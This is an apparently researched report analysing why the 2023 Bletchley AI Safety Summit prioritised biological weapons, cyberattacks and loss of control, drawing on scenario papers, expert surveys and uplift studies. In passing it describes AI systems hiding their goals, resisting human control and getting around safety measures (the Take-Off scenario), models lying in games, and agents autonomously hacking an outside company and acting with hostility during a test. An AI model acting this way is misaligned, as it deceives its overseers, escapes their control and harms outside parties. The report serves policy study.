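Officials and experts began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five: the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how widely people use them, and global cooperation. They gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as high or low cooperation, which made 32 possible combinations. The officials removed those that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose five final scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The experts did not vote on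 which scenarios were most likely, so being chosen is little evidence that a scenario is probable. More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and the first annex.

All five scenarios deliberately describe troubled futures. Officials wanted to test policies against them, so they assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies. Most of the experts they consulted thought that policy was necessary to manage the risks, so the officials left out any future that was "largely benign or favourable", though they insisted that a better future was plausible.

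This is sensible for a stress test, but misleading if somebody treats the five futures as a forecast, or as evidence that government action is necessary, because the need for action was one of the assumptions behind them. The office also commissioned a small study in which members of the public discussed the scenarios. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities and put safety first. That may be what people generally think, but reading five stories about things going wrong may also have influenced their answers.

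The scenarios were nevertheless broader than the summit's agenda. One of them, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", is about unemployment and poverty caused by automation, which the scope document had left to other forums.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revision, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it prepared with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department.

| Scenario of 2023 | Scenario of 2026 | Main change |
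|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Progress slows, but companies find new uses for existing systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Slower progress, and more attention to the benefits of models that anyone can download |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Far more firms adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | AI systems hide their goals and resist human control |
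| No equivalent | Augmented Growth | The economy booms and AI systems are mostly secure |

Officials added the Augmented Growth scenario to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". In this future, AI transforms public services, wages rise and unemployment stays stable, although many workers lose skills and can no longer manage without AI. The scenario depends on safety standards shared by allies that include the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. These shared standards are hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that their scenarios include no policy intervention by the British government. The conflict suggests that it is difficult to write a good future without including policy.

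The worst scenario is also more severe in the revision. In the Knife's Edge scenario, evaluators feared that a very capable system might be able to get around its safety measures. In Take-Off, such a system has got around them, controls critical infrastructure and conceals its goals. The revision therefore covers both better and worse outcomes than before, but the officials again declined to estimate how likely any of them is.

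Less visible changes affected which problems a reader notices. After reviewers commented, the officials made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and renamed "Safety" as "Security". The old safety scale had included biased decisions and society's values. The new one does not mention bias and covers malfunctions, malicious use, human control and whether people can understand a system's reasoning.

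The revision also tests a forecast in the second annex, which said generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. The forecast held, but only narrowly. The Government Office for Science cites a report by Anthropic of an espionage campaign that year in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report that countries agreed to support at Bletchley has a narrower task than the British papers. It is meant to summarise scientific knowledge of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and of ways to manage those risks, so that governments can argue from the same evidence. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, before the Paris and New Delhi summits. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition.

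Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report, led by Bengio as chair, have full discretion over its content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because the AI report does not need such approval, no government can strike out a finding, and the writers can work faster. But a government can more easily ignore a text it has not approved, and the report depends heavily on the chair and the people he works with.

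The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes techniques such as testing models before release, and how well they work, but leaves the choice between them to governments. This makes it easier for countries with different policies to support the report. Politics still plays some part, since the writers must decide which risks deserve a chapter.

Both full editions sort risks into three groups. Malicious use covers deliberate harm. Malfunctions are unintended failures, including loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across an economy or society.

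Within these groups, the two editions differ considerably. The 2025 edition discussed thirteen risks:

- **Malicious use:** fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliability, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs, the gap in AI research between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and infringement of copyright.

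The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and has eight sections on risk. It keeps the four kinds of malicious use in slightly altered form, along with unreliability, loss of control and effects on jobs. It adds a section on human autonomy and drops the separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the research gap. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control therefore remain on the list, while many other risks do not. The change of scope is enough to explain this, and it does not mean that the omitted harms were found to be less serious than previously thought.

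When experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. On loss of control, the 2025 edition records that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. This is more honest than a forced consensus, and a minister can see that the question is open. But the report does not give the number of experts who hold each view, so an opinion shared by five people can look as common as one shared by fifty.

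### A survey that counts the answers

The Delphi method was designed to measure expert opinion without the distortions of a meeting. Experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, so a famous professor has no more influence than an unknown analyst with the same argument. The experts may then revise their answers. Several rounds of this should reduce disagreements caused by misunderstanding and leave the real ones.

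*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. The team found people through a database, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It could track responses for the first two channels, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

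The list the experts rated came from an earlier review, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 types. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

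They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe within five years |
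|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

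MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for the public, also calls for enforceable rules and international coordination. The survey supports particular remedies less than it supports the ranking, because the team did not ask the experts which measures would work.

### How the measure changes the ranking

The same answers can produce several rankings. Suppose a panel rates two risks, cyberattacks on hospitals and an engineered disease, by dividing 100 points among the five levels. The numbers in this example are invented.

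| Level of harm | Cyberattacks on hospitals (invented) | Engineered disease (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 5 | 50 |
| 2. Minor | 15 | 20 |
| 3. Substantial | 40 | 10 |
| 4. Severe | 38 | 8 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 2 | 12 |

If "serious harm" means level 4 or 5, the cyberattacks rank first, with a probability of 40 percent (38 + 2) compared with 20 percent (8 + 12) for the disease. If the question is the probability of catastrophe, the disease ranks first, at 12 percent compared with 2 percent for the cyberattacks, even though the panel's estimates have not changed.

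The cyberattacks also have the higher average severity, at 3.17 against 2.12 for the disease. But averaging scores on a five-point scale gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor. Suppose instead that a severe event kills 10,000 people, a catastrophic one kills 2 million, and the lower levels kill too few to matter. The expected number of deaths is then 0.38 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 2,000,000 = 43,800 for the cyberattacks and 0.08 × 10,000 + 0.12 × 2,000,000 = 240,800 for the disease, which again ranks first.

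The real survey shows a similar pattern for two risks that matter for the summits. False information is among the top five risks by average severity, and AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, is not. But misalignment has the higher probability of catastrophe under business as usual, at about 17 percent compared with 12.8 percent for false information. The 17 percent figure follows from Saeri and colleagues' report that mitigations lowered the probability by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. A summit host's choice between the two risks would depend on whether the host ranked them by average severity or by probability of catastrophe. The margin of error is wide, so another panel might rank them differently.

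The order changed again when the team asked all the experts to choose their own three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and deliberate disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. Visitors to MIT's *Severity & Concern* page can switch between such measures and see how the ranking changes.

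### What the survey can tell a summit host

There are reasons to read these high probabilities with caution. People who answer a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and each respondent rated the risks closest to their own work. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Some risks were rated by as few as 34 experts, and 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America. The team described the mitigation scenario in one sentence, so experts may have imagined different measures.

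The definition of catastrophe matters even more. The survey puts a loss of 100 billion dollars at the same level as a million deaths, though few people would equate the two. The team first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars but raised it during testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who expected a large financial loss could give the same answer as one who expected mass casualties. This makes the finding about 18 risks less alarming than it sounds, and less informative about the mass-casualty events that worried the hosts of the Bletchley summit.

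With these reservations, the survey supports part of the summit's list. Weapons and cyberattacks score highly on every measure, but the team grouped them in one category, so the results cannot show whether biological weapons should rank above hacking. Support for loss of control is less direct. Misalignment is outside the top five by average severity, but "dangerous capabilities" includes AI systems' ability to deceive people and copy themselves, and covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from misuse.

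Three of the five risks rated most severe in the survey were not priorities at Bletchley. The host had left misinformation to other forums. Competition between developers and the concentration of power came up in 2023, but neither had its own session. These two may also be awkward subjects for a summit, because the governments and companies attending are the ones that compete and would gain the power.

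The survey took place two years after Bletchley, so it cannot show what a similar panel would have answered in 2023. It is also not fully independent of the summits, because the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, which study many of the risks that the summits prioritized.

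## Why cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control were chosen

In autumn 2023, the governments preparing for Bletchley had limited evidence: a few small experiments with chatbots, reports of criminals using them, and a largely theoretical argument about systems nobody had yet built. The evidence was too uneven across the three threats to explain by itself why all three reached the top of the agenda.

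### Biological weapons

In the biological weapons scenario, a person who wants to cause mass death but lacks the skill gets help from an AI system. The system explains the science, helps plan the work and suggests what went wrong when an experiment fails. The person then obtains materials, produces a pathogen and releases it, and large numbers of people fall ill. AI contributes to only some of these steps, and the danger is that it makes known routes to a biological weapon easier. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found no credible claim that AI models had suggested previously unknown routes.

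According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources. AI could supply some of the expertise, but not a laboratory or the practical skill to work in one. How much AI raises the risk therefore depends largely on which of these has been holding attackers back.

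Researchers call the extra ability that a person gains from AI "uplift", and they measure it by comparison. They divide people at random into two groups and set both the same task. Everyone may use the internet, but only one group may also use an AI system. The result is often expressed as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that people using AI succeeded twice as often as the comparison group. Without that group, the result means little, because a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds nothing for someone who could have found the textbook.

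Hardly anyone had compared chatbots with a web search by autumn 2023. In a classroom exercise that year, Soice and colleagues showed that chatbots would provide relevant and potentially dangerous information, but the exercise had no control group. British officials wrote in the summit's discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to a web search, since studies did "not yet control for this". They thought existing systems had a limited effect and expected it to grow.

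Biological weapons suited a diplomatic meeting better than almost any other subject. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, already bans their development, production and stockpiling. Nearly every country at Bletchley had joined it, including China and the United States. CSIS expected agreement to come fairly easily because it thought all of them had joined, though Israel had not. Governments could condemn the use of AI to make such weapons without changing their policies or accusing anyone in the room.

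The summit's organisers often used biosecurity as their example, according to *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the British defence think tank RUSI. One contributor used it to argue for inviting China, reasoning that if China took no part in the safeguards, people could turn to Chinese systems for the information.

When the delegates met, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, were still working on a controlled study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks, which they published in 2024. They asked 15 small teams to plan an attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large 64 percent of the time. With 15 teams, the study could have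 detected only a very large effect, and the models it tested are now obsolete. It is mainly of historical interest, because it shows that ministers put the threat on the agenda before such a result was available.

### What the laboratory trial found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory instead of assessing written plans. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.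 The trial used a virus that does not cause disease.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio is therefore 0.79, meaning the AI users did slightly worse. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being either a serious hindrance or a substantial benefit.

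Other measures favoured AI. About 69 percent of AI users managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet users had reached that point. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

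The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would.

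The results are different for tasks done on a computer. The table draws on a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams planning an attack | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 (Claude 3) | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
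| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Not listed | Uplift of 2.53 |
| Study of computer-based biology tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure |

These figures measure different things, such as accuracy on a computer and the chance of producing a virus, so the table does not show a steady rise from one year to the next.

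Novices may also get less out of a model because they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a 322-question test on problems in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, and novices with AI scored 28 percent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own, so the novices were getting much less out of AI than it could provide. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

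According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. AI systems may also do more of the work themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. If robots take over more of the manual work, a novice's lack of practice will matter less.

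### What developers have decided

Developers have had to choose safeguards while this evidence remained unsettled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened theirs because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Two months later Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the company's higher threshold for novel weapons.

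The developer Reflection used much thinner evidence as one input to a release decision. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether the company's model, Beam, gave more help than Kimi K3, a model already available. Reflection found no significant difference and concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The trial was too small to support such a broad conclusion, and comparing two models shows only whether a new release makes the situation worse than it already is.

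Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts whatever the others have already released, standards can fall across the industry without any one company deciding to lower them.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases involving individual scientists and state-backed research groups. One user had links to a military research institute. The company could not easily establish what these users intended, because vaccine research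 relies on many of the same methods as weapons development. Still, the cases suggest that a focus on unskilled people outside government covers only part of the problem.

### Cyberattacks

An AI model can find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or imitate a trusted colleague. This lets unskilled people attempt attacks that were previously beyond them, and skilled attackers reach more targets in less time. The harm depends on whether the intruder gets into the systems of a hospital, a bank or a power company. Every step before the harm can happen on computers, so AI agents could in theory carry out an attack alone.

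The argument that cyberattacks are a catastrophic risk is weakest in the step from a successful attack to a catastrophe. Chin notes that people do not usually see cyber risks as catastrophic, although some researchers believe that people underrate cyberwarfare.

Cyberattacks had the best evidence of actual misuse in 2023. Criminals were already using AI to impersonate people's contacts and write convincing fraudulent messages, and users of hacking forums claimed that ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malware in other programming languages. The discussion paper still described AI's help to attackers as limited, because the models often gave wrong or unhelpful answers. It said that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, but that defence might lag at first.

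Cyberattacks were also an obviously appealing subject for a meeting of governments, because every country has hospitals and power networks to protect and criminal hackers attack across borders. Britain made the subject even more acceptable by leaving out attacks by states. The scope document referred to misuse "by non-state actors", and the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release from the week before the summit, used the same phrase for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gradient Institute overlooked this limit in its recommendations for the summit, which listed "rogue nations" alongside terrorists.

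In Washington, much of the discussion of AI and cybersecurity was about China. CSIS pointed out after the summit that American officials and experts worried about industrial espionage and the theft of AI companies' intellectual property. Britain had similar concerns. It and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

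Britain had nevertheless invited China, and a session on state hacking would have set Britain and its closest ally against a guest they had worked to bring to the summit. CSIS thought it would have been out of place for the conversation to "descend into an argument between rivals". *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a note by the consultancy Edelman Global Advisory, reports that governments discussed national security on the second day without China. This let Britain discuss security with its allies and keep the larger meeting friendly.

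The same limit can be defended on technical grounds, because a criminal with few skills gains more from a helpful model than an intelligence agency that already employs expert hackers. Participants in the roundtable on misuse were also mainly concerned with less sophisticated attackers. But an agency can use AI to attack far more targets with the same staff, and states have the resources to do the most damage. Chin's historical example of a destructive cyberattack is Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly put about 1,000 Iranian nuclear centrifuges out of action. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, both of which attended the summit.

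Later events have made the limit harder to defend. By 2026, both criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using general-purpose AI, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Anthropic attributed the largely automated espionage campaign of 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Non-state groups also remain a concern. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, had used several AI tools for combat operations and to design explosives.

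According to Security Management, the evidence that AI helps attackers is particularly strong for finding software flaws. Attackers can buy ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware on underground marketplaces. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026 over what AI can now do in this field. But defenders also use AI, and they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

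### Loss of control

Officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or too dangerous. This could happen without anyone intending it or the AI systems resisting.

In the other scenario, AI systems actively reduce human control. A system would need both a disposition to do this and the ability to overcome people who try to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal that the system acquired in training but its developers did not intend. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system might seek both without valuing power for its own sake. Chin observes that this argument usually presents disaster as the default result of building a superintelligent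 system and leaves out the physical steps to a catastrophe, so Chin had to use a work of fiction to draw up a step-by-step example.

Loss of control had the least evidence of the three in 2023. Researchers had observed unintended goals in laboratory systems, and language models could keep up a lie in simple games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model whose output favoured one view, and many moved towards that view. These results concern separate abilities that a dangerous system might need. No system could keep itself running and copy itself across the internet, and the AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops. In the discussion paper, officials called the danger "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", even though it was one of the summit's two priorities.

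The lack of evidence for loss of control may have helped diplomacy. No government had caused a loss of control, and none wanted one. Governments with opposed interests could therefore discuss it without assigning blame, and most of what they were asked to support was research and testing. The subject could still have awkward consequences, since roundtable participants raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

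In 2023 the idea that an AI agent might attack an outside organisation on its own was mostly a prediction. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, The Irish Times reports. In the same month, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model took hostile actions against people outside the test.

These incidents show AI systems acting in ways that people had not approved, but the definition of loss of control also requires that people can no longer stop the systems. Experts still disagree about whether that will happen. Preparation is weak in any case. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, they found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically offered research directions instead.

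### Threats that received less room

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, could also cause mass casualties, but the summit did not discuss them. Computer Weekly reported that a House of Lords committee welcomed the meeting but complained that it "did not cover defence". The Labour politician Darren Jones had predicted this in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (August 2023). If China came, he wrote, "the military aspect will be off the agenda", because of tensions with the United States and the value of the arms industry to Britain.

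The UK government's explanation, given in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), was that a United Nations group of governmental experts should deal with autonomous weapons. That group had existed for years, and Britain had also taken part in a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. But the same response shows that Britain had its own interests to protect. Ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because others might use it as the starting point for a ban, which ministers considered a threat to British defence.

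The discussion paper describes the concentration of power only as a factor that could make other risks worse. Officials explained that smaller firms struggle to enter the market because frontier models cost so much to develop, and that a leading company can use its customers' data to extend its lead. Participants in the scientists' roundtable also raised the subject. Any serious remedy would have affected the companies at the summit and the few countries where they are based.

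There was better evidence for election interference than for loss of control. AI-generated material was already aiding disinformation campaigns, and when the developers of GPT-3, an early language model, tested whether people could identify machine-written news articles, they succeeded only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The government put election interference in the session on society. The subject was also diplomatically difficult because there were signs that China was using generative AI in disinformation campaigns aimed at the United States.

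Job loss is a different case because it was unlikely to cause a dispute between the guests. The discussion paper included estimates that placed information technology, finance and law among the most exposed industries. It also mentioned the possibility that new jobs would roughly offset the losses, as they had before 1980. Governments usually deal with employment through domestic policy, and testing a model before its release cannot show how many people will lose their jobs.

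### Four explanations of the selection

The choice of threats might reflect how severe they are, how much they depend on the newest models, how easily researchers can test for them, or how comfortably the invited governments could discuss them. The table compares the candidate threats on each point, using rough judgements based on the evidence of autumn 2023. It separates state and non-state cyberattacks because only non-state attacks were in the summit's scope.

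| Threat | Could be catastrophic | Depends on frontier models | Testable in a model | Easy for these guests to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Non-state cyberattacks | Possibly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, but disputed | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| State cyberattacks | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Not with the same tests | No |
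| Concentration of power | Disputed | Yes | No | No |
| Election interference | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Job loss | Disputed | Partly | No | Yes |

Clifford gave severity as the reason when he called misuse and loss of control the biggest potential risks for the global community. Severity explains why an engineered pandemic came ahead of unfair loan decisions, but not why the organisers left out autonomous weapons or limited cyberattacks to those by the attackers with the fewest resources. The government published no estimates of severity when it set the scope. Severity probably helped a threat become a candidate, but it did not determine which severe threats were chosen.

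The government relied most on novelty, limiting the summit to risks that frontier systems create or make significantly worse. Gradient Institute took this to mean risks largely specific to frontier models. Only loss of control clearly meets that stricter test. Cyberattacks are an old problem, and specialised protein-design tools contribute to the biological threat alongside general chatbots. The government's looser wording would also have included disinformation, so novelty cannot explain the final list.

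Risks that can be tested for fit the summit's remedies. The government was about to found an institute to test models, and ministers later told the UK Parliament that the Frontier AI Taskforce had shown delegates demonstrations of the risks. AI companies also came to use the same three categories. Chin chose to study weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because the leading laboratories typically test for them.

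But Chin was writing in 2025, and the companies' choices may be as much a result of the summits as a cause of them. In 2023, officials described safety testing as ad hoc and without established standards, and researchers had no controlled studies of biological uplift. They could already test models for bias and for the ability to produce convincing falsehoods, yet neither became a priority. Testability is a more persuasive explanation for why the three threats stayed on the agenda than for why they were chosen. Once companies and institutes had built tests for them, those tests produced new findings every few months, while other dangers had no similarly regular source of findings. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

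The clearest support for diplomatic convenience as an explanation comes from comparing cyberattacks by states with those by unskilled attackers. Both involve the same models and similar tests, and attacks by states can do at least as much damage. The main difference is that discussing state attacks would have set some of the guests against each other. AI helps unskilled attackers more, which is a reason to give them more attention but hardly a reason to leave states out altogether. Jones's prediction about military AI adds some support, because he made it before the government published the scope.

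Convenience explains only part of the choice. Job loss would have been easy enough to discuss, so its absence probably has more to do with the focus on catastrophe and the practice of sending other subjects elsewhere. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, before there was a guest list. His early interest explains why loss of control was considered at all, and it stayed on the agenda with so little evidence partly because it was diplomatically harmless.

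The record therefore supports a combination of explanations. Concern about very severe harms determined which risks were considered, and the government's rule about frontier systems and existing forums ruled out many others. Diplomatic convenience best explains which severe threats remained and why the host described the attackers as non-state actors. This is an inference, because no published minute or message shows an official giving that reason. The inference is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for autonomous weapons, because other forums were working on those.

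## From the closed roundtable to the public statement

Misuse and loss of control were already on the Bletchley programme two weeks before the delegates arrived. The press could not enter the roundtables, so the public learned about them mainly from texts that British officials drafted and from what participants chose to say afterwards.

### Who was in the room

In early October Clifford announced that the summit would have about 100 places, citing the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. He expected a rough split between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). Companies would get a place only if they were "building the most powerful models", which Clifford defended as a way to scrutinise the firms whose systems might be dangerous. He offered no comparable rule for choosing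 academics or campaigners. Two weeks before the summit, the department still declined to confirm any guests (Byline Times, 2023).

The UK government published a list of confirmed governments and organisations on 31 October, the day before the summit began.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for AI Safety, Stanford University |
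| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Tencent, Mistral, techUK |
| Governments other than the host | 27 | United States, China, Kenya, Brazil |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Council of Europe |

The list had 120 entries for about 150 people, so most of these bodies can have had only one or two representatives inside. Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The organisers applied Clifford's rule about companies loosely, inviting Sony, the chip designer Arm and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, none of which was building the most powerful models.

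The largest group on the list is mixed. It includes Clifford's own state body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company also listed under industry. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of them, including three from Oxford. This helps explain why Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, could describe herself as one of "very few academics" there.

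Civil society was better represented than critics had feared. The final list included prominent critics of the industry and groups that work on catastrophic risk, although Stephanie Hare, writing for RUSI before the summit, had expected civil society to be excluded. Her complaint about labour unions was correct, since none were on the list.

The list is not a record of attendance. It includes New Zealand, which was not among the countries represented when the Declaration was agreed, and omits Chile, which was. When a member of parliament asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November 2023, the UK government gave only a general description of the guests. In January 2024 a minister promised a more detailed list "in due course" and said officials were checking compliance with data protection law, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024).

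Margetts recalls 35 delegates at each roundtable. According to the UK government's programme, the four sessions on risks ran at the same time, so at 35 each they would have held 140 people, nearly everyone at the summit. Most of the people who discussed loss of control were therefore probably not in the session on democracy and inequality, and neither group had to weigh one subject against the other.

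On the second day, which was smaller, AI Now Institute director Amba Kak told government leaders and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She argued that the race to build larger models strengthens the few companies that control chips, cloud computing and data. Her argument is public because she published it, in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023). None of the three roundtable summaries that the UK government published for that day mentions the subject, though she may have spoken in a session without a summary.

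### The AI Fringe

Most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit had no place at Bletchley. CSIS reports that they gathered at the British Library, which hosted the main programme of the AI Fringe, a series of talks and panels from 30 October to 3 November. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes the Fringe as completely independent of the summit, with a different theme each day. According to Connected by Data (2024), Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran it.

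The editorial team for the AI Fringe's report included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI company Faculty, both of which also had places at Bletchley. This overlap does not fit very well with some people's view of the Fringe as a counter-summit. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) describes going from a Fringe panel to a party at Google DeepMind, where Donelan gave a speech and Neff talked to two social scientists who were about to attend the summit.

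The Fringe covered subjects that got little time at the summit, such as climate change, the future of work and ways to check whether a picture or text is genuine. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sent its head of AI policy to the summit and other staff to the Fringe. Its *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* found more agreement than disagreement about risks at the Fringe. Its staff also met people who were confused by the government's definition of frontier AI, and others who thought technology companies had pushed for the narrow focus to control the debate on regulation.

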